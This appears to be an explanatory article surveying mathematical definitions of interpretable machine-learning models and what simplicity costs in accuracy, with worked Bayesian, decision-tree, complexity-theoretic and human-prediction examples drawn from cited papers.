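# Defining interpretable models mathematically, and what simplicity costs in accuracy in the Bayesian framework

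## Background: predictive models, Bayesian inference and interpretability

Researchers in interpretable machine learning try to build predictive models that a person can follow. For example, a hospital may want a rule for judging which patients need intensive care. If its doctors can see how the rule produces an answer, they can catch a mistyped age or notice that the rule leaves out something they know about the patient. Many widely used models consist of thousands or millions of fitted numbers, too many for anyone to follow in this way.

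Asking for a model that people can follow raises two questions: how to define "interpretable" exactly enough that a computer could search for such a model, and how much accuracy, if any, is lost by requiring it. Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty as probability distributions and updates them as data arrive. It is useful for both questions because it represents what a modeller believes about the world separately from what the modeller wants.

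### Predictive models and their error

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a forecast. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, write it as f_θ(x). The input x is the description, such as a patient's age and weight, and the parameters θ are numbers fitted to past data. Machine-learning researchers call this fitting "training".

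A model can fit past data closely and still predict new cases poorly. A look-up table that stores every past case with its outcome reproduces all of them without error, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, but it cannot predict a new case. Researchers therefore set some data aside, fit the model to the rest, and measure its error on the data they set aside. This error is called the held-out error, or test error.

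*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows the gap between training and test accuracy on a classic benchmark dataset called Monk 2, using decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. CART, an algorithm from 1984, grew a tree with 16 end points that correctly classified 75.74% of the training cases but only 69.44% of the test cases. GOSDT, a method from 2020 that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with 9 end points that was more accurate on both sets, at 81.07% and 73.15%. This is only one dataset, and the difference comes from a better search, so it does not establish that smaller trees are more accurate in general.

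Most of the work on this subject measures accuracy with two scores. For forecasts of a quantity, researchers use the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 give an RMSE of √6, or about 2.4. This is higher than the average error of 2 because squaring gives large errors more weight.

RMSE measures only the error of a single best guess, while the log score also depends on how sure the forecaster was. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives a patient an 80% chance of recovery scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the patient recovers and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if not. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who gave zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this infinite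 penalty with the example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can't keep playing. For a continuous quantity such as blood pressure, the score uses the probability density at the observed value.

Many authors, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, put a minus sign in front of the log score so that lower is better. This doesn't change the ranking of forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel class the log score as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe.

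### Bayesian inference in one example

Suppose ten patients receive a new treatment and seven recover. Let θ be the unknown recovery rate. We can calculate the chance that the next patient will recover using a standard model in Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), *The Bayesian Way*.

The modeller begins with a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution over the possible rates, chosen before seeing the data. The plainest choice treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Next comes the likelihood, p(y | θ), the probability of the observed data for each value of θ. Seven recoveries in ten have a probability of about 0.27 if the rate is 0.7, about 0.12 if it is 0.5, and less than 0.001 if it is 0.2. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

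p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data. The denominator p(y) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior.

With the flat prior, the posterior is a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of 8/12, or 0.67. The mean is below 0.7 because the flat prior has the same effect as two extra patients, one of whom recovered. A modeller with good reason to expect a rate near one half could start from Beta(10, 10), which is equivalent to twenty extra patients, and would get a posterior mean of 17/30, or 0.57. After 700 recoveries in 1,000 patients, the two modellers' posterior means would be 0.700 and 0.696.

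The prior matters most when data are scarce, and its influence fades as data accumulate. Sosa and colleagues state that this happens only if the prior gives some probability to the neighbourhood of the true value. A prior that rules out every rate above 0.6 will keep the estimate below 0.6 whatever the data. Similarly, if a prior over whole models allows only small trees, no amount of data will produce a large one.

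To forecast new cases, the modeller averages over all values of θ in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y* | y) = ∫ p(y* | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

For a single new patient this gives 0.67, the posterior mean. For two new patients, averaging over the possible recovery rates gives a 72/156, or 0.46, chance that both recover, whereas squaring 0.67 gives 0.44. The averaged forecast is higher because the first recovery would be evidence that the rate is high. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses this calculation, with the same flat prior, for each subgroup of a population.

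One more quantity compares two forecasts with each other. If q is the correct distribution and p is the one a forecaster uses, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel derive it from the log score: it is the average score a forecaster loses by using p when q is correct. If the true recovery rate is 0.7, a forecast of 0.67 loses about 0.003 per patient, a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.08, and a forecast of 0.99 loses 0.78. The order of the two distributions matters. When the true rate is 0.99 and the forecast is 0.7, the loss is only 0.31, since overconfidence costs more than caution.

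### Models people can follow, and models they cannot

Three kinds of model are common examples of interpretable families, which are sets of models that people consider easy to follow.

- A decision tree asks one question at each branch and gives a forecast at each end point, or leaf. For example: is the patient over 60? If not, the chance of recovery is 0.9. If so, does the patient smoke? If yes, 0.4; if no, 0.67. The last figure could come from ten past patients in that leaf, seven of whom recovered.
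- A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits the case decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one that an algorithm called CORELS found in Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three, and otherwise no arrest.
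- A sparse linear model adds up a few weighted inputs and ignores the rest. When the weights are whole numbers, people call it a scoring system. One that Rudin reproduces has five terms, each worth one point up or down. Release at age 40 or over, for instance, takes a point off. A total of 1 means a 50.0% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95.3%.

People call these models interpretable because a reader can work through any case by hand, see which inputs count, and work out what would change if one of them were different. Rudin also points to the limits of memory, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Short models also leave less room for clerical error. If typists get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries will contain a mistake about 73% of the time, and a form with five entries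 about 5% of the time. These advantages depend on size, since nobody could follow a tree with a thousand leaves as a whole, even though it belongs to the same family as the one above.

The usual examples of opaque models are large tree ensembles and neural networks. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree may be readable, but the forecast depends on all of them. A neural network passes its input through successive layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. Anyone with the code can inspect every step. Gambhir and colleagues compare this to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a person could predict in principle but not in practice.

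Two opaque models, Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) and Gaussian processes, matter especially in the Bayesian work. BART adds up the outputs of many small trees, under a prior that keeps each tree's contribution small. A Gaussian process puts a prior directly on functions, usually one that favours smooth curves, and gives a forecast with an error range at every input. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) uses both as accurate models that need a simpler stand-in.

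The line between the two groups is less firm than these examples suggest. Gambhir and colleagues rate tree ensembles "somewhat interpretable", reasoning that a reader can trace how each input affects the output. Neural networks have also become less opaque. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a network's activity into more readable units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a set of building blocks for tracing its computation as these units do. That helps a specialist study one behaviour at a time, but it does not let anyone work through the whole model by hand, as they could with the scoring system.

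"Black box" also commonly refers to a model that its owner keeps secret. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin notes that, according to its own documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it. Defining simplicity cannot remove this secrecy, which is a matter for law and contracts.

### An interpretable model and an explanation of an opaque one

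A person can follow a small decision tree by tracing the same steps that produce its forecast. The other approach keeps the opaque model and adds an explanation, which Rudin describes as a separate model meant to replicate most of the first model's behaviour. The explanation may cover the whole model or only a single forecast.

Rudin objects that an explanation of a model must be wrong in some cases, since a perfect copy would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. Even when both give the same output, they may compute it differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so in Rudin's view the linear model could match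 the scores without showing how COMPAS computes them.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, replies that the two approaches complement each other, because a readable model also leaves out information. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have almost the same fitted line but look very different when plotted, so a reader who sees only the line cannot tell which dataset produced it.

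In their Bayesian work, Afrabandpey and colleagues fit a simple model, such as a small tree, to the forecasts of an accurate one. They offer the result both as a new interpretable model and as an explanation of the accurate one. If the hospital makes its decisions with the tree, the tree should be judged by how well it forecasts recoveries. If the hospital decides with the accurate model and shows doctors the tree as an explanation, the tree misinforms them wherever the two models disagree.

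The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are used inconsistently. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and academics treated them as interchangeable. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish them, but use "explainability" in a different sense, to mean the ability to connect a model with existing scientific knowledge.

### No agreed definition, and no agreed cost

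In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field had failed to formalise an agreed definition of interpretability, and reported Murphy's (2023) view that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. A year later, a largely overlapping team (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) wrote in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that it was still an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable. Both teams propose their own definition, so they have some interest in concluding that the question is unsettled. But Leblanc and Rudin agree without offering a definition of this kind. Leblanc cites twelve works that attempt one, and Rudin holds that an all-purpose definition is impossible because what counts as interpretable changes with the subject.

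Researchers are just as divided over whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Gambhir and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that are easier to understand can represent fewer patterns. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because even if no model in a restricted family is as good as the best unrestricted one, the family may still be the safer choice when there is too little data to find that best model.

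## Defining interpretability by the size of a model

Researchers often define interpretability by the number of parts in a model, so that a model with fewer parts counts as more interpretable. They count the leaves of a decision tree, the rules in a rule list and the conditions in each rule, or the nonzero coefficients of a linear model.

### The case for counting

Two people who count the leaves of a tree get the same number, even if they disagree about whether the tree is clear. Counting is also cheap, and an algorithm can search for the model with the best balance of error and size. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, write this search in a general form that they adapt from Rudin's group:

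minimise (average error of f) + C × (interpretability penalty of f)

Here f ranges over a chosen family of models, and C sets how much accuracy the modeller will give up for simplicity. Suppose the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree, the error is the share of cases the tree gets wrong, and C is 0.01. An extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than one case in a hundred. GOSDT, the method that found the better tree for the Monk 2 data, solves a problem of this kind.

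A precise target also makes proofs possible, which a word like "clear" does not. A researcher can prove that no tree with nine leaves fits the data better than a given one. A researcher can also plot the lowest possible error at each size and let a hospital decide whether a tenth leaf reduces the error enough to justify the larger tree. Given the limits of human memory, size is a plausible stand-in for ease of reading, although only experiments can show whether people understand small models better.

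The modeller still has to choose what to count. A tree with 16 leaves may take four questions for every patient, or it may be a long chain that takes one question for some patients and fifteen for others. The number of questions matters to a doctor with one patient, but someone reviewing the hospital's whole policy has to read every leaf, so the number of leaves matters more to them.

### Scoring the steps that build a model

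Two trees of the same size can differ in how easy they are to explain. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2019) proposes a four-stage method meant to capture this difference. The method is based on how people read models, taking a tree from the top down and a linear model one coefficient at a time.

1. Decide what counts as one interpretable step. For a tree, this could be splitting one leaf into two. For a linear model, it could be changing one coefficient.
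2. Build a path of models, m₁, m₂ and so on up to m_K, each one step from the one before. The path starts from the simplest model possible, such as an empty tree or a linear model whose coefficients are all zero.
3. Record the error c(m_k) of every model on the path.
4. Add up the errors, with weights set by a positive number γ:

L_γ = γ c(m₁) + γ² c(m₂) + … + γ^K c(m_K)

A lower score means a more interpretable path, and a model gets the score of the best path that leads to it.

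They illustrate this with 50 iris flowers of two species, which a tree must tell apart by petal length and width. Two trees each have three splits and misclassify two flowers, so neither count distinguishes them. As the splits are added one at a time, the number of misclassified flowers goes 4, 3, 2 for one tree and 7, 4, 2 for the other. With γ = 1, the scores are the sums of these numbers, 9 and 13. Someone who learns the tree with the lower score has a fairly good rule after the first split.

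Another example from Bertsimas and colleagues shows how much the choice of γ matters. The task is to estimate a child's age from height and weight, which are strongly correlated. The best linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in rescaled units, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The table gives the errors they report for several paths, along with scores calculated from those errors.

| Path | Error after each step | Score, γ = 1 | Score, γ = 10 |
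|---|---|---|---|
| Set height to 2.12, then weight to −0.94 | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Set weight to −0.94, then height to 2.12 | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Set height to 1.70, weight to −0.94, then correct height to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 | 299 |
| Take the most accurate step available each time, twice | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

The first three paths lead to the same final model. Starting with weight is a bad way to explain it, because the reader first sees a model in which heavier children are younger. That model's error is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 with no inputs. With γ = 1, the three-step path beats both two-step paths to the same final model because its early models are more accurate. With γ = 10, it comes last by a wide margin because each extra step adds a large penalty.

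Bertsimas and colleagues prove that as γ grows without limit, the model with the fewest steps always ranks first, and final error only breaks ties. The number of steps corresponds to the usual measures of size, which are the number of non-zero coefficients for linear models and the number of splits for trees. They also prove that as γ shrinks towards zero, the accuracy of the first step outweighs that of all later steps, which favours models built by always taking the best next step.

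The price of interpretability is the accuracy a modeller gives up to get a better score. To calculate it, the modeller finds the lowest error among models whose score is below some limit, and repeats this for different limits. In the age example, a modeller who insists on the best possible first step and stops after two steps gets an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25, so the price is 0.14.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. Bertsimas and colleagues also took a model that predicted the average test scores of Californian schools from the share of pupils who qualified for reduced-price lunches. Its error was 0.122, compared with 0.095 for the best linear model with all ten inputs. Four steps reduced the error to 0.097: adding average district income, correcting the lunch coefficient, adding the share of pupils learning English, and adding spending per pupil. Adding income did not reduce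 the error by itself, but it prepared for the next step.

This score mixes how well a model predicts with how easy it is to read, so the same tree scores worse on noisier data even though it is no harder to follow. The examples also measure error on the data used to build the model, where a restriction can never reduce error. On new cases, a smaller model may predict better. Finally, the measure depends on which steps the modeller chooses. Bertsimas and colleagues mention alternatives, such as adding an input and refitting all the coefficients at once, or changing coefficients only by whole numbers, as in a scoring system.

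### Counts depend on the language of description

It makes little sense to compare the number of leaves in a decision tree with the number of coefficients in a linear model. For example, a hospital might send patients to intensive care if at least three of five risk factors are present. A scoring system can express this rule with five terms worth one point each, but a decision tree that tests one factor at a time needs 20 leaves. If a rule instead applies when exactly one of two conditions holds, a tree needs four leaves, and no linear model with those two inputs can express the rule.

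Theorists who need a definition of size use a different one for each family of models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures a tree by its number of edges, and a neural network by the number of binary digits needed to write down its weights. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines the size of a rule list as the number of conditions plus the number of rules. These definitions serve their purpose, but they provide no way to compare the size of a tree with that of a neural network.

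Even within one family, the count depends on which inputs the modeller supplies. If the hospital's data include a column for the number of risk factors present, a tree with two leaves, one for three or more risk factors and one for fewer, makes exactly the same decisions as the tree with 20. In the extreme case, a modeller could supply a neural network's output as an input called "risk score", and a tree with two leaves would reproduce all of the network's yes-or-no decisions.

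A model's size indicates how interpretable it is only if people already understand its inputs. A tree that classifies photographs by their pixels could have just ten leaves, but each split would test something like whether the pixel in row 112, column 87 is brighter than 0.4. Anyone could follow these tests to the answer without learning why the photograph counts as a cat. Laub and colleagues similarly note that an image model may need different criteria from an insurance model, whose inputs come from a table.

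### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló and colleagues compare families in a way that needs no exchange rate. They ask how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's decisions. Imagine a bank that gives 3 points for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and lends to anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant with all three has 6 points and gets the loan. Three questions about this decision are:

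- **What is the smallest change that would reverse it?** One input: without the job, the applicant has 3 points.
- **What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it, whatever the others are?** Two inputs: the job and the savings are worth 5 points, with or without a guarantor. Researchers call such a set a sufficient reason.
- **If we know some inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to the same decision?** For an applicant with a job, three of the four combinations of savings and guarantor are enough.

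Anyone can check every case of a model with three yes-or-no inputs. With 50 inputs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so a computer needs a faster method than checking each one. Computer scientists call a problem easy, or solvable in polynomial time, if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method if P ≠ NP, which is the standard assumption. Barceló and colleagues define one family of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question for that family is in a strictly easier class of problems. Their results are below, with a fourth question about whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

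| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Whether a given set of inputs is sufficient | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| How many combinations give a certain answer | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

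A computer can easily answer the first three questions about a linear classifier by ranking the inputs by how much each contributes and working down the list. For a tree, it can work up from the leaves. Neural networks can represent any logical formula, so questions about them are as hard to answer as questions about logic in general.

The path to a leaf in a tree gives a sufficient reason for the forecast, but a shorter one may exist. Suppose a tree splits first on age and then, on both branches, on smoking, and every non-smoker gets the same forecast. A non-smoker's path includes both age and smoking, but not smoking is enough to determine the forecast. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find in a large tree because finding it requires combining information from many branches.

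These results match the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, except that counting is equally hard for linear models and networks. But if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring system, counting becomes easy for a linear model and stays hard for a network. Neither trees nor linear models are more interpretable overall. Barceló and colleagues also found that, under further assumptions, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36.

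Later work extends the method to other families, with some less expected results. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that combining just two linear models makes the smallest change hard to find. For trees, the number of trees matters most. With k trees of at most m leaves each, the number of steps their methods take grows like m to the power k for most of the questions they studied. Two trees with 200 leaves each give 40,000, while a hundred trees with four leaves each, also 400 leaves in total, give about 10⁶⁰.

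That is a good argument against simply adding up leaves, but it also shows the main weakness of this definition, which is that it measures how easily a machine can produce an explanation and does not limit the size of the model. No person could keep two trees of 200 leaves in mind, and a single tree with a million leaves still counts as easy for most of the questions because a computer can process it quickly. Barceló and colleagues present the definition as a test of whether a formal notion agrees with common opinion, without claiming that it is the right definition of interpretability. They also note that it covers only the worst case.

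The result also depends on whether the inputs are discrete or continuous. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and many statisticians consider it interpretable because they can plot the curves. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find if each input takes one of a few fixed values. If the inputs are continuous, it is still easy to find when the curves are splines (polynomial pieces joined smoothly), but hard when neural networks compute the curves.

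A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that each of these networks has only one input and is usually small. Its algorithm calculates how far each input could push the total towards the opposite decision, ranks the inputs, and runs a binary search on the ranking. With 64 inputs, this takes about six checks of the whole model, whereas a general network could require searching exponentially many subsets. The paper also shows why plotting the curves is not enough. From the plots for one credit dataset, a reader might conclude that a single input guaranteed a favourable decision, when small changes in either of two others could reverse it.

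Changing the question can even remove the gap between trees and neural networks. The questions above concern one decision at a time, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended the method to a model's behaviour as a whole. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) look for a set of inputs that determines the decision with at least a chosen probability, averaged over all cases, and from which no input can be left out. Finding such a set for a single decision is hard even in a tree. For the model as a whole, it is easy in a tree, and also in a neural network if the average is taken over a fixed set of data, so neither family is more interpretable by this measure.

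Ordyniak and colleagues also found that some explanations are harder to compute for unordered sets of if-then rules than for decision trees, even though the rule sets look simple. Anyone ranking model families by this method therefore has to specify the question, the kind of inputs and whether the explanation covers one case or all of them.

### Requirements set by experts in the field

Laub and colleagues take a different approach for insurance pricing. They call a pricing model interpretable if it meets a list of requirements, specific to the field, that make cause and effect within the model clear to people. By this they mean how each input affects the predicted cost of claims, and not whether the input causes accidents. Their list has six items:

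- The model shows exactly how each input affects the output.
- It shows which inputs interact, and how.
- It ranks the inputs by importance.
- It includes only inputs that matter.
- Its output moves in a known direction where experts expect it to. For example, a worse claims record should never lower the premium.
- Its output changes smoothly with inputs such as age.

They describe the last two as practical requirements, which help actuaries justify a price to customers and regulators.

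The requirements on the list can be expressed mathematically as limits on the family of models or as penalties. Laub and colleagues use an additive model with one curve for each input and one surface for each chosen pair of inputs, so the first two requirements hold by design. Where the direction of an effect is known, they compute the curve from values on a grid and require each value to be at least as high as the one before. The roughness penalty is calculated from neighbouring points on a curve. For example, contributions of 10, 12 and 14 at ages 30, 31 and 32 incur no penalty because they lie on a straight line, while contributions of 10, 15 and 11 incur a penalty of 9.

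Only one of the six items on the list is a count, and it counts inputs and pairs of inputs rather than weights. Neural networks compute many of the curves, but nobody has to understand their thousands of weights as long as the curves are visible. Leaving out the weights seems reasonable for a premium, which an actuary can explain curve by curve. It also means that a model can meet all six items while the questions of Barceló and colleagues remain hard to answer for it, since the smallest sufficient reason can be hard to find in additive models of this type.

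An agreed list of requirements lets an insurer and a regulator settle the standard before either has seen a model. Laub and colleagues argue that this reduces disagreement about whether a particular model is interpretable. But experts can still disagree about the list, and a list written for insurance has limited use elsewhere. Smoothness, for example, means nothing for a yes-or-no input such as whether a patient smokes. The modeller must also judge how many inputs and pairs to keep. A computer can check that a curve never falls, but none of the six requirements tests whether an actuary who has studied the curves can work out what a given driver will pay.

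## Defining interpretability by what a person can reproduce

The textbook chapter *Interpretability* informally defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. An actuary who can work out what any driver will pay understands the pricing model in this sense, and counting the model's parts does not guarantee that understanding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) observed that papers often make claims about interpretability without defining it. A definition based on prediction makes these claims testable, because researchers can show people new cases and compare their answers with the model's.

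A mathematical version of this definition has to describe the person as well as the model. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare the model's output with the person's own judgement of each case. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare it with the person's prediction of that output. The two approaches give different results whenever the person understands the model but disagrees with it.

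### Agreement with a person's own judgement

Pan and Zhang treat the person and the model as two systems that each turn an input into an output. They begin with the case where an observer can see only the outputs. Call the person A and the model B, and choose a small positive number δ. B is δ-interpretable by A on an input x if A can also process x and

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ

where dist is a measure of the distance between the outputs. For forecasts of a single number, it can be the absolute difference. For probabilities over several categories, Pan and Zhang suggest cross-entropy, which is the expected log score of one forecast when the other is correct, with the sign reversed. This choice causes a problem, because cross-entropy is zero only if both forecasts are certain. Two systems that both give a 50% chance have a cross-entropy of 0.69, although they agree exactly. The KL divergence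 is zero whenever two forecasts agree, so it would work better here.

An opaque model can easily match a person's outputs. In Pan and Zhang's experiments, an ordinary neural network classified 98.4% of handwritten digits correctly, so it must have matched a careful reader on nearly all of them. That doesn't help anyone follow its calculation. Their stricter definition applies to systems whose intermediate results are visible as well as their outputs. It requires each step of the model to have a counterpart in the person's reasoning, in the same order and less than δ away.

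Suppose a model counts a patient's risk factors, finds three, and converts this into a 0.40 chance of recovery. A doctor also counts three, recalls some similar patients, and estimates 0.45. With δ = 0.1, the model is interpretable by the doctor on this patient. The doctor's extra step is allowed because Pan and Zhang let the person's process be more complex than the model's. The doctor is not interpretable by the model, because nothing in the model corresponds to recalling similar patients.

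Both definitions concern a single input. To cover a whole set, Pan and Zhang calculate u, the share of inputs on which the model is δ-interpretable. Here is a made-up example with five patients, using outputs only:

| Patient | Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
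| 5 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With δ = 0.1, the condition holds for patients 1, 2 and 4, so u = 3/5 = 0.6. If δ is 0.2, patient 3 also qualifies and u rises to 0.8. If δ is 0.05, only patients 1 and 4 remain and u falls to 0.4. A value of u therefore means little unless the researcher also reports δ.

### Training a network with a user's help

Pan and Zhang call a model completely human-interpretable if a person can match every step on every input, or very nearly. Checking this directly would require a written description of how people reach their answers, which they argue nobody can supply, for three reasons. First, people may recognise the same object in infinitely many ways, including some they are not aware of. A reader may see a "4" as an angled stroke with a vertical line across it, as a vertical stroke joined to a plus sign, or simply as a 4. Second, researchers cannot describe the space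 of all such processes, so they cannot search it. Third, too little is known about human cognition to write any one of these processes as a formula.

They therefore replace the definition with something a user can check, which is whether each neuron in a network corresponds to a meaningful concept, such as a colour or a horizontal line. Their method trains the network one layer at a time:

1. Train the current layer and all later ones to predict the answer, leaving the earlier layers fixed.
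2. Show the user how each neuron in the current layer responds to a sample of images. The user selects the neurons that correspond to a meaningful concept.
3. Freeze the selected neurons and train the others again. One penalty keeps their activity sparse, and another discourages them from duplicating the neurons already selected.
4. Repeat until the user has selected every neuron or finds no more to select, then go on to the next layer.

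The first test used handwritten 1s, 4s and 7s in red, green or blue, for nine categories in all. The trained network had five neurons in its only intermediate layer, and each one matched a colour or a line direction. It classified a blue 1 by combining "blue" with "vertical stroke". For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network had two intermediate layers. Some of its neurons responded to lines at particular angles, and others to corners and loops. The network classified one image as a 2 mainly because it had a corner at the bottom left, a horizontal line along the bottom and a sloping line in the middle.

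Pan and Zhang then measured accuracy on normal images and on images altered to mislead the network. These alterations, called adversarial attacks, change the pixels slightly to increase the network's error. People can usually still read the altered digits, so a network that uses the same features as people should be harder to mislead. The table shows the share of MNIST digits that three versions of the network classified correctly under one type of attack.

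| Attack strength | No constraint | Sparsity penalty only | User-selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 0.1 | 0.712 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| 0.2 | 0.265 | 0.355 | 0.392 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.051 | 0.061 |

The constraint did not reduce accuracy on normal images, although MNIST is an easy test. At strength 0.2 it raised accuracy by 0.127, but the sparsity penalty alone accounts for 0.090 of that. The remaining 0.037 may not come from the user's choices, because the full method also penalised duplicate neurons and the sparse network did not. The difference was larger on the coloured digits at strength 0.1, where accuracy was 0.321 with user selection and 0.190 with sparsity alone. At strength 0.2, all three networks had accuracies between 0.033 and 0.037 on these images.

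These results also allow a rough check against Pan and Zhang's own definition. If a person reads every altered MNIST digit correctly and with confidence, then at strength 0.2 the person and the best network can agree on at most 39.2% of the images, so u is at most 0.392 on this set. A user had approved each of this network's neurons, but that is clearly a weaker requirement than matching the person's answers. It also leaves out the last step, in which the network adds up the evidence from its features, so someone could recognise every stroke detector and still be unable to predict the network's answer. Pan and Zhang did not test whether people could make such predictions.

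One part of the method does calculate agreement using δ and u, but no person takes part in the calculation. After a user approves a neuron on one dataset, the method stores a small detector that imitates it. On a new dataset, the method automatically accepts a neuron if the detector's output is within δ of the neuron's on more than a share u of the images. The definition works well here because the neuron and the detector are both available as formulas.

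### When the model is right and the person is wrong

In the made-up hospital data, the doctor gives patient 5 a 0.30 chance of recovery and the model gives 0.85. If about 85% of such patients recover, the model is right, but with δ = 0.1 it counts as uninterpretable on this patient because the doctor is wrong. This would be true even if the model were a three-leaf tree that the doctor carried on a card. The stricter definition gives the same result because the last step it compares is the output.

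This limits how interpretable an accurate model can be. If a model classifies 95% of cases correctly and a doctor 80%, the model must be right and the doctor wrong in at least 15% of cases. They can agree on at most 85%, so u cannot exceed 0.85. A model that gave the doctor's answer in every case, including the mistakes, would have a u of 1. That's a serious drawback for anyone who wants to learn from an interpretable model or use it to correct their own judgement.

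Pan and Zhang partly answer this by requiring the model's steps to match some possible human decision process, not necessarily one that a particular doctor uses today. A doctor who had learned from the outcomes of patients like patient 5 might reason as the model does. But this makes the definition much broader, and they say that nobody can list the possible processes.

### Predicting a model without agreeing with it

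Barbiero and colleagues avoid the problem by separating what a person believes about the patient from what the person can work out about the model. Suppose a tree gives smokers over 60 a 0.4 chance of recovery. A doctor may believe that a particular 70-year-old smoker has a 0.8 chance and still be able to work out that the tree predicts 0.4. Under Pan and Zhang's definition, the gap between the doctor's belief and the tree's prediction means the tree is not interpretable on this patient for any δ below 0.4. Under Barbiero and colleagues' definition, the tree can still be fully interpretable to this doctor.

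They propose four conditions, which they expect to be sufficient:

1. The person can predict the model's output by working through its decision process. They call this inference equivariance.
2. The model keeps only the information it needs for the task. Telling cats from dogs does not depend on the brightness of any one pixel, so an interpretable model should discard it. This is information invariance.
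3. The quantities in the model mean what the person's words mean. If the model has a variable called "red", it should apply to the things the person calls red. This is concept-closure invariance.
4. The model belongs to a family the person can reason about. For someone who can reason only about linear models, it has to be linear. This is structural invariance.

Barbiero and colleagues call these conditions symmetries because each describes something that stays the same under a change, such as a translation from the model's variables into words. They state the conditions in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. Most of the category theory they use concerns diagrams with two routes from one corner to the opposite one. A diagram "commutes" if both routes always give the same result.

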